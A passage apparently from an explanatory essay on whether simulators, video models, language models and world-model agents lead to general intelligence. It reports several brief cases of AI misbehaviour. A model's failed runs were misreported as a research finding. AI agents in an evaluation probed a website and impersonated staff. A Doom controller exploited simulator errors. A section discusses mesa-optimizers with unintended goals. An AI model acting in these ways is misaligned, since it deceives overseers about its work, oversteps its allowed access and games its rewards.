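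The models also handled unseen cases within the training range much better than cases outside it. In the collision videos, they did well on unseen pairs of speeds if the training data surrounded those pairs on all sides. This is encouraging for believers in scaling, because a large enough collection of videos might surround almost every ordinary situation. Such a collection would help less with unprecedented situations, such as the cyclones that were stronger than any in a weather model's records.

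Kang and colleagues used small models and a very narrow world, and models might learn more general rules from real footage than from a few million clips of coloured balls. The best way to check this is to test the much larger public models, even though nobody can control their training data.

### Physics tests of current video models

*Motion Without State* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models, including Wan 3.0, Seedance 2.0 and MiniMax-H3, and collected more than 5,000 videos. Each model received a picture of a ball on a track or above a set of angled plates and generated what happened next. The researchers compared the generated motion with the output of a physics simulator.

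A ball released from rest cannot roll over a hump higher than its starting point, because it lacks the energy. In the generated videos, it crossed 43 of 49 such humps. The ball sped up and slowed down with the bumps in the track, but it gained very little speed on a long downhill slope. Li and colleagues found that its speed behaved as if the model retained information about the slope for less than a second, whereas a real ball's speed depends on the whole drop since its release.

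MiniMax-H3 put the ball in a tray in 98% of videos when the prompt said it would come to rest there, but in only 2% when the prompt left the outcome open. The physics simulator, which has no prompt, put it there 91% of the time. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same worry, that an apple might fall in a video because the prompt asked for a falling apple and not because the model has captured how things move.

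Even the strength of gravity in the models' clips depended on the length of the clip. The models stretched or squeezed an event to fill the time available, so the same fall took much longer in an 8-second clip than in a 3-second one. The implied gravity decreases with the square of the fall's duration, so a fall that takes 8/3 times as long implies gravity about seven times weaker. Li and colleagues measured differences of 5.6 to 7.3 times. This would be unexpected in a simulator that computes each moment from the last, but it might happen in a program that composes a whole clip at once.

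Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, tested six models in a way that does not depend on the clip's speed or the camera. Each scene contains two objects that must obey the same law. Two blocks of different mass sliding down equally steep and equally rough ramps, for instance, should reach the bottom together. For most of the laws they tested, the score is:

score = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

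Here *a* and *b* are two measurements that should be equal, such as the arrival times. If one block takes 2 seconds and the other takes 3, the score is 0.8. If one takes three times as long as the other, the score is 0.5.

| Model | Average physics score |
|---|---|
| Wan 2.2, 14 billion parameters | 0.42 |
| Google's Gemini Omni Flash | 0.41 |
| Google's Veo 3.1 | 0.38 |
| Wan 2.2, 5 billion parameters | 0.21 |
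| NVIDIA's Cosmos 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.20 |
| NVIDIA's Cosmos 2.5, 2 billion parameters | 0.15 |

All six models score around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality, so realistic pictures are a poor guide to realistic physics. Thozhiyoor and colleagues found that the larger models did better on most of the eight phenomena, yet they state that making a network larger does not improve its physical consistency. The larger Wan model beat the smaller one on seven phenomena and had double its average score. The larger Cosmos model did better than the smaller one on five and worse on three. Every model did poorly on momentum, with no score above 0.08.

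*Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* tested 25 models on videos of robots at work and also found serious failures of physical realism. These results fit Kang and colleagues' conclusion that scaling has limits, but they are weaker evidence about the cause because the public models differ in design and training data as well as size.

### Physics inside the network

A network that makes poor videos may still represent physics internally, just as the taxi network could have had a map despite the impossible street map. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) probed three video models with 5 to 14 billion parameters. They made 600 simulated videos of balls rolling, colliding and flying through the air, added noise to them, and recorded each model's activations as it began to remove the noise.

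Simple probes could read the balls' speed, direction and momentum, and the strength of gravity, from the activations. The same kind of probe did much worse on gravity when it read the compressed video directly, so the networks must have computed gravity's strength by combining information from several frames. They stored the result near the object it concerned. Probes that read only the 1 or 2% of positions around a ball did better than those that read the whole scene.

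Before a collision, the activations already held considerable information about the ball's speed afterwards. The probes still worked to some extent when the experimenters changed the background, camera angle or object's shape. In one test, Kneifl and colleagues reversed the direction in which a ball rolled by editing the activations, which shows that the network used that information.

This is better evidence of learned physics than a realistic picture would be, but the models had an advantage because Kneifl and colleagues gave them noisy versions of videos in which the physics was already correct. Recognising how strong gravity is in a correct video is easier than keeping it constant in a new one. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, since a video model can represent a ball's speed and the pull of gravity yet fail to keep the rest of the clip consistent with them.

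### Visual tasks that nobody trained Veo 3 to do

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, provides the strongest evidence here for the prediction version. The researchers tried Veo 3 on 62 kinds of visual task and measured its performance more closely on seven. They gave it a picture and a written instruction, then judged the video it produced. Veo 3 did the tasks "zero-shot", meaning without special training for any of them.

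The video model Veo 3 could outline the edges in a photograph, separate objects from their background, complete symmetrical patterns and simulate the use of tools. Its best of ten attempts at edge detection scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised program. In mazes on a 5-by-5 grid, it had to slide a red circle to a green one without crossing a wall. It succeeded at least once in ten attempts for 78% of the mazes, while Veo 2, released a few months earlier, did so for 14%.

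Allowing ten attempts makes a model look more reliable than it is. If every maze were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on 14% of attempts would solve 78% of mazes within ten tries. Results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On one set of symmetry puzzles, the best prompt had a success rate 64 percentage points higher than the worst.

Some of Veo 3's apparent ability may come from a language model that rewrites each prompt before Veo 3 receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. When they tested a language model by itself, Gemini 2.5 Pro, it could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles or robot navigation tasks from the picture. When the mazes were written out as text, Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small ones but worse on 9-by-9 ones. An image-editing model matched or beat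 Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but failed completely on irregular ones.

Unlike any weather model so far, Veo 3 gained skills in tasks other than forecasting, through training to generate video. It was much better at these tasks than Veo 2. The tasks are all visual, but they are varied enough to be evidence that prediction can lead to broader ability. Wiedemer and colleagues expect video models to become general tools for vision, as language models have for text.

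That breadth seems to come from web video, which shows people drawing, sorting, editing pictures and probably solving mazes, and from Veo 3's ability to connect such scenes with written instructions. Weather records contain nothing comparable. The breadth did not depend on accurate simulation, since even the later Veo 3.1 scored only 0.38 on Thozhiyoor and colleagues' physics test.

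## Language models: how text prediction led to general ability

Veo 3's skills probably came from footage of people doing things. Text records far more of what people do and think than footage does, and language models, which are trained to predict text, provide the strongest evidence for the prediction version of the argument. A language model begins as a simulator in which the text so far is the state and *f* adds the next token (a word or part of one). Developers then train the model further in other ways, so its final abilities do not all come from prediction.

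### The scaling hypothesis

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text from the internet, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples. Given several English words and their French translations, it could translate the next English word. Its parameters did not change as it did this, and nobody had designed it to learn this way.

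*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by GPT-3, presents the view that intelligence comes from simple learning methods applied to varied experience at huge scale. The strong form of the hypothesis holds that once researchers have one design that scales, larger networks will develop more sophisticated behaviour by themselves. The weak form, which the essay attributes to DeepMind, holds that researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one at a time, although each may improve with size.

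The main evidence was a formula that fitted models of many sizes:

loss = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

*C* is the computing used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. Loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-3's training used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73, or a typical *p* of about 18%. With a thousand times more computing, the formula gives a loss of 1.24, or a typical *p* of about 29%.

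The formula predicts loss but not abilities. According to the essay, there was no known numerical prediction of when GPT-3's abilities would appear. Weather models' errors fall along similar curves, but this has only improved their forecasts, so something about text must explain the difference.

The essay begins its explanation with prediction error, measured in bits per character. Guessing characters at random gives an error of 8 bits. A model that has learned which letters are common has an error of about 5 bits, and one that can also spell has an error of 3 or 4. People's error is about 0.7. The later gains are tiny but much harder to achieve. Choosing between "he" and "she" at random in a sentence about Janelle adds one bit of error, which is only 0.014 bits per character in a 70-character sentence. The last fractions of a bit depend on knowing whether ice cream melts in a freezer, or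 which dinner guest is plotting against another.

Memorising also becomes harder as the data grow. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, so a network that has to predict many of their sums can store a method of addition more compactly than a table of answers.

This reasoning shows that a perfect predictor of text would need extensive understanding. As the essay concedes, it doesn't show that training would produce such a predictor. Training might need more text than exists, or the network might keep learning facts without learning to reason. The second worry was reasonable, since the network that predicted orbits did so without learning Newton's law. The success of language models is therefore an empirical discovery about large networks trained on text, and it may not extend to other data.

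### Physics problems and office work

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in 11 areas of theoretical physics. A world expert could typically do one in about a day or less, but the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions. Without web search, both models still got 46, which suggests that they had memorised much of the physics literature.

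One of the problems is about the disturbances that develop when a fluid flows over a flat plate. Astra got the right answer. The expected method is to write and run a simulation of the flow. A climate model solves related equations on a far larger scale, but it can't take this question as input.

The only problem that no model solved required working backwards from a curve to the equation that produced it, although its wording was also tricky. The other problems mostly required applying known techniques to new cases. Chandra and colleagues note that agents have solved important open problems in mathematics but have made no comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In the researchers' experience, which they could not quantify, agents have poor taste in choosing problems and are slow to change direction when a problem proves too hard.

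Language models did less well on a test of ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any of the tasks. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of benchmark results.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria for human work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic despite having many examples of Epoch's style. The models did better at coding and data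 analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. Epoch had already dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably.

The two results are compatible. Each physics problem had one answer that a program could check, while much of the office work needed a person to judge it. Epoch's standard is also demanding enough that many people would fail it. Language models are closer to general intelligence than any other system discussed here, but they still don't reliably notice when their own results make no sense.

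### Why text is different from weather data

Suppose a story says that a woman has to catch a train at 8, lives half an hour from the station and is setting her alarm. To predict the alarm time, a program has to combine her goal with a plan for reaching it. It should give 7 o'clock a high probability and 9 o'clock a very low one. A program that predicts text must therefore imitate agents, which a program that predicts air pressure never has to do.

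In text, a task often appears next to its solution, as in exam answers, recipes and replies to requests for help. A network trained on such text learns that a request is a strong clue to what comes next, so a user can give it a new task in words, which isn't possible with a weather model because it has no input for a request.

Traffic records also result from people's plans, but they reveal little about the reasons behind them, however large the records become.

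Language models therefore support a restricted form of the prediction version, in which prediction can lead to general ability when people with general ability produced the data. A defender can reply that a universal simulator would also train on text. Such a simulator might well become intelligent, but researchers would then have to check whether simulating the atmosphere had contributed to its intelligence.

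### Characters and the program that writes them

In the 2022 essay "Simulators", a writer known as janus compared a language model to the laws of physics. The network is a rule for continuing text. The characters in that text, which janus called simulacra, can have goals even though the rule has none.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a similar account in "Role play with large language models" (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A person chooses an object at the start and keeps to it. A chatbot may say it has chosen one, but if the user regenerates its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. On this account, the model maintains many possible characters at once, and each new piece of text narrows the range.

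The characters that a language model simulates are much easier to reach than the mathematicians in a simulated Earth. A few opening lines can prompt the model to simulate a mathematician, and the character's words are the model's output. Users can therefore draw on the characters' abilities even if the model has no goals of its own.

Later writers gave more weight to training after the prediction stage. *Simulators vs Agents*, a series of essays from 2025, concludes that real systems combine the properties of tools, agents and simulators, in a mixture that depends on how developers train them. One essay in the series, *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, illustrates this with an AI that trades shares. If the system is mainly a simulator, it will act as its character would, so if that character is a fairly honest trader, it would usually refuse to trade on inside information but might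 give in under enough pressure. If the system is mainly an agent, it will use its knowledge of people to serve its goal, and penalties for breaking the law may teach it only to avoid detection. The essay reasons from examples and reports no experiments, so its predictions still need testing.

### What later training adds

A model trained only to predict ordinary text is awkward to use. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in text. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on requests paired with good responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the tokens it predicts now come from helpful replies.

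Reinforcement learning trains a language model to earn rewards rather than to predict text. In one form, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers use people's preferences between answers to build a reward model, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs no human feedback. A program checks the model's output and gives a reward of 1 if, for example, a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

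In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same problem. Suppose it writes eight, and the two right answers get a reward of 1 while the six wrong ones get 0, for an average of 0.25. Training makes the right answers more likely because their reward is 0.75 above the average, and makes the wrong ones less likely because their reward is 0.25 below it. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

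### Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. To see why the number of attempts matters, suppose a base model (one that has not yet had this training) has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. The training raises its chance on the first to 80% and lowers its chance on the second to zero. The average share of problems solved is then:

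| | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 92% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. In one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. On the Minerva test, with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version.

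Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes on a set of school mathematics problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it had solved, which suggested that lucky guesses were not the main reason for its success. They concluded that the training made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. In contrast, a small model trained on solutions written by a stronger model beat its base model however many attempts each was given.

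A test from November 2026 supports the same conclusion. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score of Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 2.1 percentage points, while its score with 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. This is weak evidence by itself, because on a test with 30 problems the same fall would mean solving 19 instead of 20.

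*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that a model can go beyond its base model if it trains on a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. This is plausible because practice on easier problems could raise the chance of solving a harder one above zero, giving the training a success to reinforce. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as open, and its subtitle credits the training with "a few decisions the base model would not make". It also cites findings that base models already backtrack and check their work. Yue and colleagues left open whether training on a larger scale, or with many rounds of interaction, would change their result.

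The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one matters less for long tasks. Suppose a calculation takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one attempt in 38,000. If training raises that to 99%, it will finish 37% of attempts. The base model could already do each step, but only the trained model can do the whole calculation in practice. Many of the physics problems are probably like this, since an agent has to find the right method, adapt the equations and write working code.

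Prediction therefore probably gave the models most of their knowledge and many of their basic reasoning skills. Later training made them follow instructions and complete long tasks far more reliably, which was possible because the base model sometimes succeeded already. A model trained on text will occasionally write a correct proof, which reinforcement learning can reward. A weather model generates only maps, so it would never produce a proof to reward.

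### Goals that nobody specified

Reinforcement learning might also give a model goals that its developers did not intend. In "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that training searches for a program that scores well, and that this program might itself search, comparing possible actions and choosing the one that best meets an internal objective. They called such a program a mesa-optimizer. Its objective could differ from the score used in training, just as people use contraception even though evolution selected them for having children.

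Suppose a program earns a reward for every coin it collects in a maze. It can learn a fixed route if the coins are always in the same places, but if they move around, it has to learn what to look for. If every coin in training lies beside a lamp, the program could learn to look for lamps, and nobody would notice until it entered a maze where the lamps and coins were apart.

For this to happen, the task must be varied enough that searching works better than stored responses, and the network must be large enough to do the search. An objective about the outside world gives the network an advantage in training only if its outputs affect later rewards. Writers in the 2025 debate proposed that planning becomes more useful as the delay between an action and its feedback grows. A model trained on prediction gets feedback after every token, and its guess does not change the text that follows. A model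 trained with reinforcement learning may write thousands of tokens before the checker gives a reward.

Bad behaviour does not by itself prove that a model has such an objective. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report on three events in October 2026, in which AI agents taking part in another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. An unintended internal goal could explain this behaviour, but the agents could also have been pursuing their assigned task too single-mindedly or playing the part of a hacker.

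Weather prediction offers very little opportunity for this process. The training data are a fixed record, which a forecast cannot change. A large network might still search internally, for instance for winds that fit the pressure, but the objective of that search would be a consistent map. Predicting weather also doesn't require representing anyone's goals, whereas a language model has learned to represent the goals of many characters, and later training could strengthen one of them. Some developers train weather models on several consecutive forecast steps, which lets an early output affect later errors. This slightly rewards the model for making its simulated weather easier to predict, but gives it no way to affect the real weather.

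## Agents that plan or train inside simulators

A weather model cannot act on the weather, but engineers could attach a second program that chooses actions. The component version of the argument depends on how much this second program would have to contain. In the inhabitant version, intelligence would develop in agents that practise inside an unmodified simulator. Researchers have built systems of both kinds, mostly for games and robots.

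### A controller with 867 parameters

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an agent for a car-racing video game out of three parts:

- The vision network, with about 4.3 million parameters, compresses each frame of the game into 32 numbers.
- The memory network, with 422,368 parameters, takes those numbers and the latest action and predicts the next 32 numbers. It also keeps a summary of the game so far in 256 numbers of its own.
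- The controller decides how much to steer, accelerate and brake.

Together, the first two parts simulate the game. The controller is a single formula:

action = *W* × (32 numbers from vision and 256 from memory) + *b*

Each of the three actions needs 288 weights and one constant, which makes 3 × 289 = 867 parameters, or about one in every 5,500 in the whole agent.

Ha and Schmidhuber collected training data by letting a program drive at random 10,000 times. The vision and memory networks learned from these recordings without any information about the score. An evolutionary search then tried many controllers in the game and based new ones on those that scored best. The finished agent averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. The best earlier agent had averaged 838. A controller that received only the 32 numbers from the vision network averaged 632,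 so the memory network's predictions helped a great deal.

The component version would predict this, since nearly all of the agent is simulator. But the game came with a score to aim for, and random driving gave the memory network examples of most of what can happen on a track. Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder environments to require an agent that explores, because an agent can reach some parts of a world only after learning how to get there.

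### Winning in the model and losing in the game

For a second game, based on Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber replaced the game with the simulator during training. The player has to dodge fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. The memory network learned to predict when the player would die as well as what would appear next, so a controller could practise entirely inside it. The researchers could also adjust how random the simulated game was:

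| Randomness setting | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest setting, the simulated monsters never fired, so almost any behaviour got a nearly perfect score. The controller trained at this setting did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. In early experiments, a controller also learned to move in a way that made simulated fireballs vanish as they formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

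More randomness made these tricks unreliable, so the controller had to learn to dodge. The best randomness setting produced a score well above the 750 needed to solve the game, but finding that setting required tests in the game itself.

The same problem can affect any planner that searches a simulator for good results. Suppose a simulator scores 1,000 plans that each deserve 10 points. It scores 999 of them correctly but gives the last one 50. Its average error is only 0.04 points, yet a planner that picks the highest score will choose the one plan with an error of 40. Searching for high scores favors errors that make plans look successful, whereas a forecaster encounters a model's errors only by chance. High average accuracy, the standard for comparing weather models, is therefore not enough to make a simulator safe to plan with.

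### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Later systems applied the same idea to richer worlds. In the video game Minecraft, getting a diamond takes a long series of tasks, such as gathering wood and making progressively better tools. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer 3, the first program to find diamonds without human examples or a planned sequence of lessons. Every copy the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps of play.

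Its successor, Dreamer 4, had to learn without playing the game at all. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, together with their mouse movements and key presses. Training had three stages:

1. A model with 2 billion parameters learned to predict the video from the players' actions.
2. The researchers extended it to predict which actions a player would take for each of 20 tasks, and which events would earn a reward.
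3. The agent practised inside the model by reinforcement learning, with the model supplying both the scenes and the rewards.

In this design, the current task can affect the simulated world only through the agent's actions. This avoids the fault in the video model, which usually put a ball in a tray when the prompt asked for that result and almost never did otherwise. Training also discourages the agent from straying far from how people played, which should give it fewer chances to exploit errors in the simulation.

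Hafner and colleagues then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 real games of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find one. An agent built from Gemma 3, a model trained on far more text and images, was trained to imitate the same players and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

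Learning to predict Minecraft was thus better preparation for playing it than Gemma's broad training, and practice inside the model improved the results further. Both findings support the idea that a good simulator makes acting easier. But people had chosen the tasks, labelled the rewards and written the fixed sequence of instructions that led the agent towards diamonds. The model had also learned what diamonds and iron look like from people's exploration.

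### LeCun's case for leaving out detail

Yann LeCun, one of the best-known advocates of world models, argues in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that a system with a world model can start from a desired result and search for actions that would produce it, even in a situation it has never encountered. He says that a pure language model does not search this way, although he accepts that systems that generate many answers and pick the best do search in a sense.

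LeCun's argument gives little support to making simulations ever more detailed. He thinks intelligence depends on finding a description that leaves out whatever nobody can predict. The law relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature works because it ignores the positions of individual molecules. Physicists could in principle describe a conversation with quantum field theory, but the calculation would be useless for predicting what anyone says next. LeCun wants models with several levels, in which the higher levels drop detail to predict further ahead. Refining a climate model's grid adds detail instead, although the model's parameterisations are abstractions of the kind he has in mind.

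Models trained mostly on text can now do research calculations in physics, which weakens his case as a claim about intelligence in general. The case is stronger for robots, which have to predict the results of their own movements.

### Robots that plan towards a picture

Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested the idea on robot arms in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the abstract features of missing parts of a video, instead of their pixels. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, the 300-million-parameter V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. It predicts how the features will change after a given movement.

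To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner then solves:

chosen movement = the one that minimises |predicted features − features of the goal picture|

The robot's planner simulates 800 random movements, keeps the best, draws 800 more that resemble them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot then makes the chosen movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

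Assran and colleagues tried this in two laboratories that were absent from the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. The arm always reached the right position. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a program trained to imitate recorded robot sessions, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. The differences are large, though 20 attempts per task is a small sample.

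Predicting features also made planning much faster. The planner using V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to choose each movement, while one using the video generator Cosmos needed four minutes and considered only a tenth as many candidates. That is about 2 milliseconds per candidate for V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 for Cosmos. The Cosmos planner never completed the pick-and-place task. In support of LeCun's approach, *From Generation to Simulation* cites a study which found that training to predict, rather than to reconstruct images, makes a video model's internal features informative about actions.

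The goal picture is not always enough. Suppose a cup stands on the left of a table and the picture shows the cup and the robot's hand on the right. To fetch the cup, the hand must first move left, which makes the scene look less like the picture. A planner that looks only one step ahead would avoid that movement. Assran and colleagues therefore did the long-range planning themselves. They supplied two extra pictures, one of the hand gripping the cup and one of the cup near its destination, and fixed when the robot should switch from each picture to the next.

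### What a larger simulator adds

The component version predicts that a simple planner will do better once its simulator improves. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) came close to testing this by enlarging the predictor from 22 million parameters to 8 billion while keeping the encoder and planning method the same. The training data came from 12 types of robot.

The prediction error followed a formula:

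error = *A* × *C*^(α − γ ln *C*) + *E*

*C* is the computing used in training, *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited computing, and *A*, α and γ are constants fitted to the results. Planning improved along with prediction. On a real robot arm, larger models were better at grasping, lifting and moving objects. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping something, while smaller ones often opened it by accident. In a simulated kitchen, only models trained with more than 10²² operations could solve object tasks in which the robot first has to move away from its goal. They did so from a single picture.

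This is the best evidence for the component version, because the gains came from the simulator. Zholus and colleagues barely changed the planner, adjusting only how far ahead it looked on harder tasks. But a larger predictor was not reliably better when they used an older encoder, so size alone was not enough. The tasks were also still a narrow set of manual skills. A person still had to provide the picture, and a better model of how objects move would not give the system a goal.

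Another recent robot system combines simulation with a model already trained on images and text. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) reports an average success rate of 78.8% on four tasks with real robots, compared with 65.0% for the best competing system. In simulation, the system completed 80.8% of familiar basic tasks, 60.0% of familiar tasks with several parts, and 30.6% of unfamiliar tasks with several parts. The last result shows that it is still far from being able to handle most new tasks.

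### How much real-world data a simulator needs

In the Understanding AI article discussed earlier, Timothy Lee argues that accurate simulation takes a lot of real-world data, and he compares the problem with chess. Chess programs kept improving long after one beat the world champion, and Lee thinks that people who expect superintelligence have drawn the wrong lesson from this success. One important difference is that the rules of chess are short and complete, while nobody has equally complete rules for a kitchen or a human body. A chess program therefore has a perfect simulator from the start and can play millions of games without anyone collecting more data.

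Recent systems show that ordinary video can replace much of the data that includes recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues gave their model the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, and it still gained most of the benefit of having them all, or the entire benefit by one measure. It also learned to apply the actions in parts of the game that it had seen only in video without recorded actions. V-JEPA 2-AC needed less than 100 hours of data from a robot.

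But real data was still needed. RoboJEPA used 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions, more than 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC, and Zholus and colleagues describe such data as scarce and expensive to collect. Lee's objection is therefore best read as describing a limit on speed. An agent that tests drugs on simulated patients could run a million trials overnight, but if the simulation lacks the enzyme that causes a side effect, the agent will not discover that side effect until someone finds the enzyme in a laboratory and adds it to the simulation.

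Small differences between a simulation and reality can also make a learned skill fail. V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer from a single camera which way the arm will move, and it makes errors when the robot's base is out of view. Assran and colleagues manually tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. A common remedy in robotics is to vary the lighting, friction and weights in a simulation so that reality resembles one more variation. The extra randomness in the Doom experiment worked similarly. This method helps with conditions that the designers thought to vary, but not with factors they didn't know about, such as an unfamiliar enzyme.

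### A language model inside generated worlds

SIMA, the agent that took instructions in Genie 3's generated scenes, now has a successor that also trains in them. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes this successor, which Google DeepMind built from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small language model that can also process images. It sees only the screen and controls games with a virtual mouse and keyboard. Most of its training data came from people playing games. Google DeepMind then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks devised largely by people.

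SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate in the games it had trained on. In Minecraft, which it had not trained on, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. Because it retains Gemini's language abilities, it can follow instructions in French or find "the house colored like a ripe tomato".

Before this training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the game tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. Broad knowledge of the world was not enough to make either model able to act in one. The training also reduced scores by about 8% on a programming test, 15% on mathematics and 20% on science questions. Choosing actions in a racing game took only 867 parameters, but here it required training on a large amount of human gameplay. This weakens the claim that the ability to act is a modest addition.

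The researchers then had SIMA 2 practise without human examples. Genie 3 generated city scenes, one Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model watched each attempt and scored it out of 100. SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the tasks set in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

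An agent trained this way may learn to score well without doing the task. The researchers partly addressed this in ASKA, a Viking survival game, by instructing the improved agent themselves. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

This is the closest existing system to the inhabitant version, because an agent gained skills inside a learned simulator and used them in different scenes. But the agent started with Gemini's knowledge, most of which came from material people had produced. To learn what the simulator contributed, researchers would have to start with a network that had not been trained on such material.

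The experiments also took place only in virtual worlds. *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes Julian Togelius, who researches games and AI at NYU. He called SIMA 2 an interesting result but said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games".

In all of these systems, the goal came from outside the simulator:

| System | Goal | Actions | Exploration |
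|---|---|---|---|
| Car-racing agent | The game's score | Steering, accelerating, braking | Random driving |
| Dreamer 4 | 20 tasks that researchers chose | Mouse and keyboard | Recorded human play, then practice inside the model |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Pictures from researchers | Small movements of one arm | Recorded sessions in which people steered a robot |
| RoboJEPA | One picture from researchers | Commands for 12 types of robot | Recorded sessions that people or other programs controlled |
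| SIMA 2 in Genie 3 | Tasks and scores from Gemini | Mouse and keyboard | The agent's own attempts |

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) points out that the separation lets one model serve many objectives without relearning how the world works.

### Creatures that arose in simulated worlds

Simulated agents given very simple goals can develop complicated behaviour. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over obstacles. Training produced six phases of strategy, because each success by one team gave the other a new problem to solve.

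The agents learned to use tools without being rewarded for it, which is good evidence that competition can produce skills beyond the stated goal. But people chose the objective and the learning method, and supplied the useful objects. The agents' inventions were new uses for boxes and ramps, and nothing in their world would have rewarded them for learning language or arithmetic.

In "The Ecosystem Path to AGI" (2021), Claes Strannegård and colleagues proposed simulated ecosystems as a route to general intelligence and presented one called Ecotwin. Each animal has some fixed reflexes and a network that converts signals such as energy and water into a single number, its happiness. A second network learns to choose actions by reinforcement learning:

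reward = happiness now − happiness one step earlier

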